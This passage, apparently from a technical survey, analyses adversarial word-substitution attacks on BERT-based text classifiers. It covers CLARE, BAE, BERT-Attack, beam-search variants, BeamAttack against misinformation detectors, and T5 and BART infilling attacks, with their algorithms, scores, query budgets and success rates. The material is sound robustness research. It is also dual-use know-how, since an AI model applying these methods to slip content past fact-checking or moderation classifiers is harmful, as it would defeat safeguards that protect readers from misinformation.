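4. Apply the highest-scoring action that remains and query the victim. Stop if the label has changed.
5. Otherwise return to step 4, up to a limit of *T* actions. If the label still hasn't changed, the attack fails.

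Suppose the victim model gives the cybersecurity item a probability of 0.97 for its correct topic (the numbers are invented). At "cybersecurity", the best Replace lowers this probability to 0.58, the best Insert to 0.66 and the best Merge to 0.52, so CLARE keeps the Merge. At "resigned", the best action is an Insert that lowers the probability to 0.90. CLARE applies the Merge first, and applies the Insert only if the model still predicts the correct topic.

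Step 3 prevents repeated edits at one place. Without it, the attack might merge "New York" into "Seattle" and then replace "Seattle" with "Boston".

In one successful attack, CLARE edited a technology story in which Sprint was discussing "a network the chipmaker is building to deliver live television". CLARE merged "the chipmaker" into "Qualcomm", which the sentence had already named, and replaced "live" with "cable". The classifier then labelled the story as business. The Merge loses no information, but cable television is not the same as live television.

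Insertions can do more damage to meaning. In one example from a task about whether one statement follows from another, a woman tries a spell, "but nothing happened". CLARE changed this to "but nothing unexpected happened", which keeps every original word but no longer implies that the spell failed.

### How much each action contributes

Li and colleagues compared CLARE with BERT-Attack on 1,000 AG News items, using the same similarity filter for both. They also ran CLARE with one action at a time:

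| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE, all actions | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| Insert only | 68.1% | 7.2% | 93.1 | 0.74 |
| Replace only | 66.7% | 7.7% | 85.6 | 0.72 |
| Merge only | 47.2% | 6.2% | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.71 |

In an item of average length (46 words), CLARE changed about three words and BERT-Attack between three and four. A Merge counts as one changed word if it keeps one of the two words it merges, and as two if it keeps neither.

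CLARE leads BERT-Attack by 15.7 percentage points. Replace alone leads by 3.3 points, so the other 12.4 come from adding Insert and Merge. Insert and Replace are about equally strong by themselves, differing by only 14 texts in 1,000. Merge is weaker, at least partly because it can act only on noun phrases and so has fewer places to edit.

Li and colleagues attribute the 3.3 points to ordering, since BERT-Attack chooses its positions without considering which words will go there. But the comparison doesn't isolate ordering, because replace-only CLARE also masks the original word and uses a probability threshold, while BERT-Attack does neither. Using RoBERTa instead of BERT is a less likely explanation, because it changed CLARE's success rate by less than one point.

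CLARE also beat BERT-Attack by 3.5 to 10 points on the seven other datasets in the paper. Its lead over TextFooler on Yelp was smaller (79.7% against 77.0%), but CLARE changed 10.3% of the words and TextFooler changed 16.6%.

On AG News, 64% of CLARE's replacements fell on nouns, and about 48% of its insertions went into noun phrases. Nouns carry most of the information about a news item's topic, so a topic classifier is most vulnerable to edits there, but these edits also easily change who or what the story is about. In one published example, CLARE turned "Many studies" into "Many European studies" in an item on sugary drinks, adding a detail that the source doesn't contain, and the classifier moved the item from science to world news. In another, CLARE garbled a company's name in a business item, turning "Federated Department Stores" into "Federated Department Apple Stores", and the classifier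 labeled the item technology.

### Insertion in BAE

BAE has three modes that insert words. BAE-I adds a token to the left or right of an important word. BAE-R/I either replaces the word or inserts a token beside it, whichever works better. BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts a token beside the replacement. Only BAE-R+I is limited to inserting next to replaced words, although the CLARE paper describes BAE as a whole this way.

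BAE-I changed the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, although two of the three inserted words are praise.

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested all the modes on the same classifiers. The table gives the BERT classifier's accuracy on their four largest test sets:

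| Dataset | No attack | BAE-R | BAE-I | BAE-R/I | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 85.3% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| MPQA (opinions) | 90.7% | 43.9% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 97.0% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| TREC (questions) | 97.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% | 20.2% |

When BERT was the victim, insertion (BAE-I) did better than replacement (BAE-R) on all seven datasets. BAE-R beat TextFooler on only one dataset, while BAE-I beat it on five and BAE-R/I on all seven.

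Garg and Ramakrishnan then counted the texts that BAE-R/I could break and a more restricted mode could not. The figures are shares of all test texts, again with BERT as the victim:

| The text falls only if the attack can | MR | Subj | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| insert | 24.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| replace | 12.9% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| do both | 5.7% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

The two rows above the last also include the texts counted in the last row. Subtracting these leaves 18.6% of MR texts that insertion alone broke and replacement alone could not, and 7.2% for which the reverse was true.

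These figures also show a weakness of greedy search. On MR, accuracy under BAE-R/I was 23.7 points lower than under BAE-R, but for 24.3% of texts, BAE-R/I succeeded and BAE-R failed. The 0.6-point difference implies that BAE-R succeeded and BAE-R/I failed on about six reviews, even though BAE-R/I can make every edit that BAE-R can. A greedy attack that chooses an insertion because it looks best at an early step can miss replacements that would have worked.

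BAE-I's texts had the highest similarity scores of any mode. On MR they averaged 0.958, compared with 0.871 for BAE-R. Garg and Ramakrishnan explain that insertion keeps all the original words in order. But adding "unexpected" to "nothing happened" also keeps the original words in order, and it changes the meaning, so a high score after an insertion is weak evidence that the meaning stayed the same.

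### Which word to attack first

TextFooler and BAE measure a word's importance by deleting it, and BERT-Attack by masking it. Deletion and masking each take one query per word. To test how much the ranking matters, Li and colleagues had BERT-Attack go through the words in three orders on MNLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier's accuracy before the attack was 85.1%.

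| Order of attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 90.7% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 68.0% | 15.0% |

The ranking raised the success rate and reduced the number of edits, but even with the worst order the attack succeeded on two thirds of the texts. Random order hurt TextFooler far more on AG News, but in that test Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words constant, whereas here BERT-Attack could make up for a poor order by changing more words. The attacked sentences were also short, at about 11 words on average, so there were few unimportant words to waste an edit on.

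Ranking words by deletion or masking can be misleading because it measures the effect of removing a word, not of replacing it. For example, removing "Qualcomm" from a news item might greatly lower the probability of the label "technology", but replacing it would have little effect if all the candidates were other technology companies.

CLARE avoids this problem by scoring the position and the new token together, but this requires a query for every candidate at every position. An AG News item of 46 tokens has 92 masked versions for Replace and Insert alone. If 20 candidates passed the filters for each version, CLARE would make 1,840 queries before applying its first edit. BERT-Attack averaged 213 queries for a whole attack on the same dataset. The CLARE paper measures success, edits, fluency, grammar and similarity, but not the number of queries.

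Fazla and colleagues tried a more elaborate ranking in BeamAttack, their attack on misinformation classifiers, but the simpler ranking, which needed fewer queries, was usually the better choice. The elaborate ranking used LIME, which makes many altered copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision. Against a BERT fact-checking model, LIME raised the semantic similarity of the edited texts from 0.82 to 0.84, but the number of queries per text rose from 733 to 5,520. Against a BERT rumour classifier, LIME lowered the success rate from 90% to 70% and nearly tripled the queries.

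### Beam search over CLARE's actions

CLARE scores each action once, on the original text, and never revises an edit. It can therefore miss edits that work only in combination. If an item contains both "cybersecurity" and "software", removing either word still leaves the other as evidence of the topic. Each edit then scores poorly, although the two together might change the label.

Liu and colleagues kept CLARE's actions, thresholds and masked language model but changed the search. Their attack, PDBS, keeps ten partly edited texts at a time. In each round it rescores the possible actions on all ten texts and picks the ten best for each. It then applies the ten best of these hundred actions. It stops when one of the new texts changes the label, or after ten rounds.

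PDBS also uses a different score. CLARE looks only at the probability of the true class. PDBS uses the gap between the true class and its strongest rival:

*s*(*a*) = *p*f(*y* | *a*(*x*)) − max over *y′* ≠ *y* of *p*f(*y′* | *a*(*x*)).

The label changes when the gap between the true class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes falls below zero. Suppose one edit leaves three classes with probabilities of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and another leaves them with 0.50, 0.41 and 0.09, listing the true class first. CLARE ranks the first edit higher because the true class's probability is lower, at 0.48 instead of 0.50. PDBS ranks the second higher because the gap is smaller, at 0.09 instead of 0.22. With two classes, both scores give the same order.

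To separate the effects of the search and the score, Liu and colleagues allowed PDBS up to 20 edits, the same limit as CLARE:

| Attack | AG News: success | AG News: words changed | MNLI: success | MNLI: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| Beam search, CLARE's score | 88.1% | 7.8% | 93.2% | 4.6% |
| Beam search, new score | 93.5% | 9.2% | 98.9% | 4.8% |

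On AG News, the new search added 9.0 points and the new score added another 5.4. The 9.0 points include the benefit of rescoring after every edit, which CLARE does not do. The additional successes required more edits, presumably because they came from texts that were harder to attack.

Yelp has only two classes, so the new score makes no difference there and the whole gain must come from the search. The success rate rose from 79.7% to 99.2%, and the share of changed words fell from 10.3% to 4.9%, even with PDBS limited to ten edits. CLARE had evidently been failing on many reviews where its own three actions were enough to fool the classifier.

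The better search did not make the edits more faithful. The item about Federated Department Stores reported the company's "first drop in sales since November". PDBS left the company's name intact but inserted "online" before "sales". This edit is more fluent than "Federated Department Apple Stores", but it changes the meaning from a drop in sales to a drop in online sales.

### What a wider search costs

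BeamAttack shows how much computation this kind of search can require. It takes candidates from RoBERTa, a masked language model, but does not insert words. It searches until it has found a set number of texts, usually ten, that fool the classifier, and then returns the one closest in meaning to the original.

The table compares it with BERT-Attack against the strongest victim in the tests, a RoBERTa classifier that had already seen adversarial examples in training:

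| Task | BERT-Attack: success | BERT-Attack: queries | BeamAttack: success | BeamAttack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 67% | 1,782 | 100% | 4,597 |
| Propaganda | 32% | 118 | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact-checking | 79% | 164 | 100% | 499 |
| Rumours | 41% | 952 | 87% | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 | 68% | 198 | 100% | 6,491 |

At 100 posts a day, the fact-checking attack would take five days and the rumour attack about five months. The success rate for rumour detection is 87% here and 80% with BERT as the victim, well below the figure of over 99% in the paper's abstract.

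Much of the expense brought little benefit. On 30 propaganda texts, Fazla and colleagues varied the number of partly edited texts that the search keeps, along with the number of candidates per word:

| Texts kept | Queries | Success rate | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% | 0.56 |
| 60 | 7,152 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 100% | 0.63 |

The success rate reached its maximum at 20. Going from there to 100 multiplied the queries by twelve and raised the similarity by 0.07.

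A wide search can also make the text worse, because it ranks words by their effect on the victim classifier and finds odd words that happen to affect it strongly. BeamAttack introduced "facts" into 559 of 6,503 successful texts, "advertisement" into 488 and "caps" into 301. In one fact-checking example, it replaced "together" with "pants" in "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together". Fazla and colleagues suspect that the large beam contributed to such choices.

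A genetic algorithm can take more computation than beam search. In the BERT-Attack paper, the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018 needed 6,493 queries and 2,582 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 454 queries and 16 seconds for BERT-Attack. It also succeeded less often, leaving the classifier with 45.7% accuracy instead of 11.4%.

### Recent ways to save queries

Some attacks from 2025 and 2026 prepare in advance so that each attack needs fewer queries. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, build a dictionary of substitutions that have already fooled a sentiment classifier. They do not use a masked language model. The substitutions come from a modified TextFooler, which they run on IMDB reviews containing the 200 most frequent content words. Each substitution then receives a score that combines four things:

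- how far it lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label
- how much LIME attributes to it
- how often it has changed a label
- how much it alters the meaning, which counts against it.

The attack has one dictionary for positive reviews and another for negative ones. It applies the highest-scoring substitutions that match the review, up to 30, until the label changes. It then restores any original words it can without changing the label back.

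Two dictionaries are necessary because substitutions rarely work in reverse. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive prediction negative, but the reverse swap does not reliably turn a negative prediction positive. When Enhos and colleagues reversed the substitutions for positive reviews, the reversed set overlapped by only about 5% with the substitutions for negative reviews.

Against a BERT classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of reviews with an average of 27.49 queries. The best earlier method in the comparison needed 39.26, and BERT-Attack needed 787. However, the 27.49 average excludes the work of building the dictionary on the victim itself and running 2,000 practice attacks, which at about 28 queries each would add some 56,000 queries. An attacker without that access could build the dictionary on a similar model. With such a dictionary and no practice attacks, the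 attack averaged 31.22 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of reviews. That average is still low enough for a platform that allows 100 posts a day.

Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. For TextFooler, Enhos and colleagues report 107 queries per IMDB review, while the BERT-Attack paper reports 1,134. Reviews in the BERT-Attack tests averaged 215 words, so deleting each word once would take about 215 queries, twice the lower figure. The two teams must have used reviews of different lengths or counted queries differently.

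Genetic algorithms have also become more efficient. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, which stores each variant of a text as a list of positions and replacement words. To combine two variants, it copies each replacement from either parent with a probability of one half. To mutate one, it picks a random word and searches a word embedding for nearby candidates, using up to four words on either side as context. GAversary doesn't use a masked language model, although it hides the word in a similar way.

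On the MR film reviews, GAversary cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. GAversary made 133 queries per text and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 63 queries and 13.7% for BAE. Singh and colleagues place no constraint on part of speech or similarity in GAversary, which may explain some of its advantage. Without these constraints, GAversary several times replaced "the" with "per".

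*RL-ATTACK* keeps the masked language model and trains it against the victim. Its proposer is BERT, with all but about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters frozen. Training replaces tokens at random positions with samples from BERT's predictions and rewards each edited text *x′* with

*r* = α [*p*f(*y* | *x*) − *p*f(*y* | *x′*)] + (1 − α) USE(*x*, *x′*),

where α sets the balance between fooling the victim and preserving the meaning. The training adjusts the free parameters so that replacements with high rewards become more probable. It needs only the victim's output probabilities, so the attack remains black-box. The attack itself then works much like BERT-Attack: it ranks the tokens by importance and tries the trained model's top candidates in turn.

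On sentence-pair tasks, this reduced the victim's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. BERT-Attack averaged 19 queries on the MNLI sentences and left accuracy at 7.9%. As with the dictionary attack, the 20-query figure excludes queries made in training. Training on the victim's responses can also teach the model to exploit quirks that have nothing to do with word choice. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", so that the sentence ended in "peopleg", and the classifier's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral".

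## What a single mask cannot express

BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all build their edits one token at a time. This works for changing "great" to "decent", but it causes trouble with rare words, with names and phrases, with edits that make sense only once complete, and with words whose effect depends on a neighbour. Researchers have measured the first two problems, while the other two are supported mainly by argument.

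### Words made of several subwords

BERT fills each mask with one token, so a single mask cannot produce a word that BERT splits into subwords. *R&R* (2021), a paper by Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues on an attack of the same name, gives the example of "hyperparameter", which BERT splits into "hyper", "para" and "meter". If an attacker replaces the whole word with one mask, BERT can suggest "setting" or "value", but not "hyperparameter".

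BERT-Attack gets around this by leaving the word in the text. A word of *t* subwords then occupies *t* positions, and BERT returns a list of *K* tokens for each. Li and colleagues turn the lists into candidates in three steps:

1. Form every combination of one token from each list, which gives *K*^*t* combinations.
2. Join the tokens of each combination into ordinary text.
3. Use BERT to compute the perplexity of each combination, and keep the *K* combinations with the lowest.

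With *K* = 50 candidates per subword, a word of two subwords has 50² = 2,500 combinations, and a word of three has 50³ = 125,000. BERT predicts the candidates for each subword separately, so many of the combinations are not words, and the ranking has to find the few that are. Every combination also has as many tokens as the original word, so a one-token word still gets only one-token replacements.

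To see how much this step contributes, Li and colleagues ran BERT-Attack again and skipped every word that BERT splits:

| Dataset | Split words | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | attacked | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| | skipped | 7.1% | 4.3% | 0.74 |
| MNLI (first sentence) | attacked | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.68 |
| | skipped | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0.63 |

On Yelp, the success rate fell only from 94.7% to 92.6%, presumably because most texts contain other words that the attack can change instead. The extra step raised the average time per IMDB review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, which suggests the attack rarely had to score a list as long as 125,000.

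### Several masks filled at once

The obvious way to write a phrase is to use more masks. But a masked language model predicts each mask separately, so the probability it gives to a pair of tokens is simply the product

*q*(*a*, *b* | *x̃*) = *p*(*a* | *x̃*) × *p*(*b* | *x̃*),

where *x̃* is the text with both positions masked. Suppose that "She moved to ____ ____ last year" has only two possible completions, "New York" and "San Francisco", and that they are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "San" a probability of 1/2 each at the first mask, and "York" and "Francisco" 1/2 each at the second. The products are then:

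| Pair | True probability | Masks filled independently |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| San Francisco | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| New Francisco | 0 | 1/4 |
| San York | 0 | 1/4 |

Half of the probability falls on places that don't exist, although each individual prediction was correct. More training cannot remove this error. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this point about independent predictions in general.

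Taking the most probable token at each mask doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.4 for "Mexico City", 0.3 for "New York" and 0.3 for "New Orleans". The most probable token is "New" at the first mask, with 0.6, and "City" at the second, with 0.4. The result is "New City", which has a true probability of zero. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) uses "New City" as an example of this kind of mistake.

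Kang and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest possible error. Let *H* be entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The error of filling all masks at once, measured as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, is at least

*C* = Σ*ᵢ* *H*(*yᵢ* | *x̃*) − *H*(*y*₁, …, *yₘ* | *x̃*).

In the example with two cities, each mask has one bit of uncertainty and the pair also has one bit, so *C* = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the context fully determines every token, *C* is zero and filling the masks independently does no harm.

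Their experiments use diffusion language models, which write text by filling many masks in each step. One task was to shuffle a list of *n* items. A model that fills all positions at once succeeds with probability *n*!/*n*^*n*, which is 1.5% for six items. Filling two positions per step raises this to 31%, and filling one per step raises it to 100%. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the task fell towards zero on longer lists whenever it filled more than one position at a time, as the formula predicts.

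Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured the cost for BERT itself. They masked two tokens in each of 1,000 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and XSUM, a dataset of news summaries. They then compared BERT's independent predictions with a joint distribution over the pair, which they fitted so that it agreed as closely as possible with BERT's predictions for one mask at a time. The table gives the perplexity of the two original tokens:

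| Dataset | Masked tokens | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | random positions | 19.0 | 12.7 |
| | side by side | 74.7 | 21.6 |
| XSUM | random positions | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| | side by side | 39.3 | 8.4 |

The gap is much larger for neighbouring tokens, which are the ones an attacker needs for a phrase. On SNLI, the joint distribution gave the original neighbouring pair about 12 times as much probability (geometric mean over examples). The larger version of BERT did worse on neighbouring tokens when it predicted them independently, with perplexities of 104.1 and 103.9. But the joint distribution is impractical for an attacker because each example took more than 28,000 runs of BERT.

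A remedy that needs less computation is to fill the masks in turn. Once "New" is in the text, BERT can condition on it and will almost certainly put "York" after it. *PIG* (2026) notes that this takes one model run per mask, while filling all the masks together takes a single run. An attack that keeps 50 candidates for the first mask and completes each of them needs 51 runs for a two-token phrase. It also needs a fixed number of masks in advance.

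R&R picks three consecutive words at random, replaces them with two, three or four masks, and samples a token for each mask independently, without updating the predictions for the others. Xu and colleagues argue that updating would be inefficient, and BERT already gives each position its own predictions. The attack then scores the whole text for fluency, similarity to the original and effect on the victim classifier, and usually discards bad combinations of tokens.

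With a minimum USE similarity of 0.95, R&R succeeded on 54.1% of AG News items against a BERT classifier, compared with 28.8% for CLARE and 16.8% for TextFooler. On the MR film reviews, it succeeded on 63.4%, compared with 48.4% and 26.0%. R&R also searches differently from CLARE, so the extra masks may not explain all of the improvement. But the results show that independent masks can be good enough for an attack that discards most of its proposals. R&R rewrites 50 copies of a text up to 200 times each, which can mean 10,000 queries to the victim classifier. An attack on a film review took 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 14.4 for CLARE and 0.45 for TextFooler.

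### Edits that need a plausible text in between

An attack could also write a phrase with several single-token edits in a row. Li and colleagues write that CLARE's three actions, Replace, Insert and Merge, allow "conversion between any two sequences". This is true of the actions alone, because insertions and merges can bring a text to any length and replacements can then change every token. But CLARE as a whole is much more restricted, because each edit has to pass its filters.

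Take "She flew to Seattle on Monday" and suppose that the attack needs "New York" in place of "Seattle". Three routes begin with a single edit:

| First edit | Text in between | What stops CLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Insert "New" before "Seattle" | She flew to New Seattle on Monday | "New" is very unlikely before "Seattle", so it should fall below the probability threshold of 0.005 |
| Replace "Seattle" with "New" | She flew to New on Monday | "New" is very unlikely before "on", and CLARE allows no second action at the same position to add "York" |
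| Replace "Seattle" with "York" | She flew to York on Monday | The sentence is fine, but CLARE chose its insertions while "Seattle" was still there, so "New" is not among them |

The third route fails only because CLARE scores every action against the original neighbours. PDBS, the beam search over CLARE's actions, rescores them after each edit, so it could insert "New" before "York". But it could do so only if the version with "York" were among the ten texts it keeps, which depends on how that version affects the victim model.

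CLARE can turn "New York" into "Seattle" with one Merge, but it cannot lengthen a name in a single step.

This argument is based on how CLARE works, and Li and colleagues do not measure how often the problem matters. Their published output probably contains an example of it. In a baseball report, CLARE changed the opening "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", and the classifier changed its label from sport to world news. CLARE chose each new token with the original text around it, so nothing ensured that the two new tokens would fit together.

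An attack that fills one mask at a time can still produce many phrases by making several edits. *ValCAT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues), which presents an attack that edits whole spans, gives the example of replacing "awesome" with "pretty good" in "This place is awesome". CLARE could make the same change in two steps, since the possible intermediate sentences, "This place is good" and "This place is pretty awesome", are both ordinary. It could also reproduce one of ValCAT's actual outputs in two steps, in which "yesterday posted" became "recently reported". The single-mask restriction matters most for names and fixed expressions, where one word makes little sense without the other.

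The search must also accept each intermediate text, and CLARE's search favours edits with an immediate effect on the victim. Xu and colleagues therefore let R&R accept changes that lower a text's overall score. If the score falls by *d*, R&R keeps the change with probability exp(−*d*). With their settings, a drop in similarity from 0.95 to 0.90 lowers the score by one point, so R&R accepts it 37% of the time if nothing else changes. Doubling the original perplexity lowers the score by five points, so R&R accepts it only 0.7% of the time. The attack can thus pass through a text that has drifted in meaning, but seldom through one as odd as "New Seattle".

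### Words that matter together

The last problem arises before the attack has proposed any words. TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack measure importance one word at a time, which can hide the importance of a phrase. Consider a classifier that correctly labels "The food was not good" as negative (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| The food was not good | 0.95 | |
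| without "not" | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| without "good" | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| without both | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Not" gets a very high score and "good" a very low one. But TextFooler skips stop words, and standard lists of stop words include "not". The attack will try "good" late or not at all because its score is so low. The phrase "not good" matters, and an attack could replace it with "mediocre", but no single-word score shows that the phrase matters.

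Single-word scores also underrate words that back each other up, such as "cybersecurity" and "software" in the same news item.

Deng and colleagues make this argument when they object that earlier attacks overlook interactions between words. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, also criticise attacks that change single words independently. Both teams score whole spans instead, but neither isolates the effect of doing so. Deng and colleagues compare spans of different lengths. Lei and colleagues replaced their phrase edits with TextFooler's word replacements, which raised perplexity on Yelp from 56.8 to 92.8, but this changed both the unit of editing and the source of the candidates. It is therefore unknown how many successful attacks single-word scores miss.

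### Rewriting by repeated resampling

One way to keep the masked model and still change whole phrases is to go over the text many times. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, do this with an attack called RewritingSampler. Starting from the original sentence, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random position and mask its token.
2. Run BERT to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
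3. Multiply each probability by a weight that favours tokens which keep the sentence close to the original.
4. Sample a token from the result, put it in the text, and continue from there.

The weight for token *z* is

exp( −κ × max(0, σ − *s*(*z*)) ),

where *s*(*z*) is the cosine similarity between the edited sentence and the original. To compute it, the attack represents each sentence by the sum of its word embeddings, leaving out stop words. The attack starts with σ = 0.98 and κ = 1,000, so a token that would bring the similarity down to 0.97 gets a weight of exp(−10), or about 0.00005. If no edited text fools the classifier in the first round, a second round lowers σ to 0.95.

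A sum of embeddings ignores word order, so words can move around the sentence. In one example, "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" became "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier's prediction changed from world news to business. The new version restructures the whole sentence but keeps its meaning, and an attack that edits each position once could hardly produce it.

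Even so, resampling one token at a time gets stuck on words that predict each other. If the attack masks "i" in "i am", BERT will probably return "i". Xu and colleagues therefore also tried replacing blocks of several tokens in one step. The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News after the attack, counting only edited texts that stayed within limits on perplexity and similarity:

| Attack | Perplexity up to 2×, similarity at least 0.95 | Perplexity up to 5×, similarity at least 0.90 |
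|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| RewritingSampler, 1 token | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| RewritingSampler, 3 tokens | 78.7% | 49.6% |
| RewritingSampler, 5 tokens | 81.5% | 49.3% |

Under the looser limits, increasing the block size from one token to three lowered accuracy by another six points, which is some evidence that editing one token at a time restricts the attack. Under the stricter limits, larger blocks weakened the attack because they changed the text too much. The comparison with TextFooler is less informative because the similarity limit uses the same kind of embedding that guides RewritingSampler, and TextFooler was not designed to meet it.

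The method also lacks a guarantee that usually comes with this kind of sampling. If all the one-mask predictions came from a single joint distribution over texts, repeated resampling would eventually produce texts in proportion to their probability under that distribution. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains why the predictions may not come from one. For a text of two tokens and a vocabulary of *V* entries, a joint distribution has *V*² − 1 free parameters. The one-mask predictions have 2*V*(*V* − 1), about twice as many, and training does not force them to be consistent. Torroba Hennigen and Kim note that picking positions at random still leads to one stable distribution in the long run, but that distribution may not match BERT's predictions.

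RewritingSampler needs far more computation than BERT-Attack. It makes up to 100 passes over a news item and runs BERT once per token in each pass, so a 50-token sentence can require up to 5,000 runs, while BERT-Attack gets its candidates from one run. The team's graphics card ran three passes per second, so a full attack on such a sentence would take about 33 seconds. Queries are less of a problem, since the attack needs to test only the 100 resulting texts on the victim.

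RewritingSampler also needs a separate BERT for each class, fine-tuned on texts from all the other classes. This makes the edited texts more likely to fool the classifier, but also more likely to actually belong to another class. With only two classes, the model that rewrites negative reviews is fine-tuned only on positive ones. One reviewer complained that a film's ideas "just won't fly with most intelligent viewers". The attack's version begins "this rather intelligent movie tries to buy the audience out", and the classifier labelled it positive, which is arguably correct.

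The replacements can also change the facts in a text. In a technology item about Czech phone companies, a total fine of $1.7 million "for breaching competition rules" became an average of $3.2 billion "for breached banking rules". The classifier then labelled the item as world news.

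## Replacing a whole span with an infilling model

T5 and BART can fill a single blank with a sequence of any length. Like BERT, they read the text on both sides of the blank, but they write the missing words one at a time, and each new word depends on those already written. Two attacks from 2022 use this ability to edit several consecutive words at once. ValCAT (Deng et al.) uses T5, and PLAT (Lei et al.) uses BART.

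### Filling a blank word by word

Both models consist of an encoder, which reads the whole text with the blank in it, and a decoder, which writes from left to right until it produces a stop symbol. Let *x̃* be the text with the blank. The probability of filling it with the tokens *z*₁ … *z*ₘ is

*p*(*z*₁ … *z*ₘ | *x̃*) = ∏*ₖ* *p*(*z*ₖ | *z*₁ … *z*ₖ₋₁, *x̃*).

If "New York" and "San Francisco" are the only possible completions of the earlier example, "She moved to ____ last year", and are equally likely, a perfect infilling model gives "New" and "San" a probability of 1/2 each. Once it has written "New", it gives "York" a probability of 1. Each real city therefore gets 1/2, and "New Francisco" gets zero. BERT, filling two masks independently, would put half its probability on places that don't exist.

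In the example with three cities, "New" is the most probable first word, at 0.6, and "York" then has a probability of 0.5. "New York" therefore has a probability of 0.3, less than the 0.4 of "Mexico City". Choosing the most probable word at each step no longer produces "New City", but it can miss the most probable phrase.

Unlike a model that fills a single mask, an infilling model can generate a rare word made of several subwords, or a phrase whose number of tokens isn't set in advance. It also inserts the whole phrase in one edit, so the attack never has to pass through an incomplete text such as "She flew to New on Monday".

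The model still has no access to the words it replaces, so it can fill the blank in "The food was ____" with "not worth the money" as easily as "really good". A longer blank makes this worse because it hides more of the original. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem in ValCAT and leave better training methods to future work. ValCAT and PLAT also differ in how they choose which words to blank out.

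### ValCAT: windows of up to three words

ValCAT assumes soft-label access and works as follows:

1. Slide windows of one, two and three words over the text. Score each span by replacing it with a symbol for an unknown word and querying the victim.
2. Rank all the spans in a single list, whatever their length, and take the highest.
3. Have T5 propose edits of two kinds. Replace puts a blank in place of the span, and Insert puts a blank in front of it. A replacement can be at most two words longer than the span.
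4. Discard candidates that change too many words or whose USE similarity to the original is too low.
5. Query the victim with each remaining candidate. If any of them changes the label, return the one most similar to the original.
6. Otherwise, keep the candidate with the greatest effect on the victim, drop all spans that overlap the edited one, and take the next span in the list.

The attack fails if it reaches the limit on edits before the label changes.

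The score of a span, *D*ᵧ, is TextFooler's word score applied to several words at once, including the extra term for a changed prediction.

Hiding a whole span at once can reveal neighbouring words that matter together but seem unimportant when tested separately. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "terrible, awful service" a probability of 0.99 for "negative" (the numbers are invented). Hiding either adjective lowers this only to 0.97, because the other remains, so each word scores 0.02. Hiding both lowers it to 0.40 and raises "positive" from 0.01 to 0.60. The pair scores 0.59 + 0.59 = 1.18 and goes to the top of the list.

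The score does not solve every problem of this kind. In "The food was not good", hiding "not" moved the classifier from a confident "negative" to a confident "positive", while hiding "not good" left it undecided, so "not" scores 1.82 and "not good" only 0.45. ValCAT would edit "not" first and then drop "not good" from the list because the two overlap. A three-word window also cannot cover both "cybersecurity" at the start of a news item and "software" at the end.

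Longer spans tend to score higher because hiding more words removes more evidence, and ValCAT makes no adjustment for length. A text contains almost equal numbers of one-, two- and three-word spans, but in successful attacks 38% of the replaced spans had three words, 36% had two and 26% had one. The replacements were somewhat shorter, and a third were single words.

Replace made up 62% of the edits and Insert 38%. Insertions were often adverbs or adjectives, as when ValCAT adds "quite" to "I like this interesting movie".

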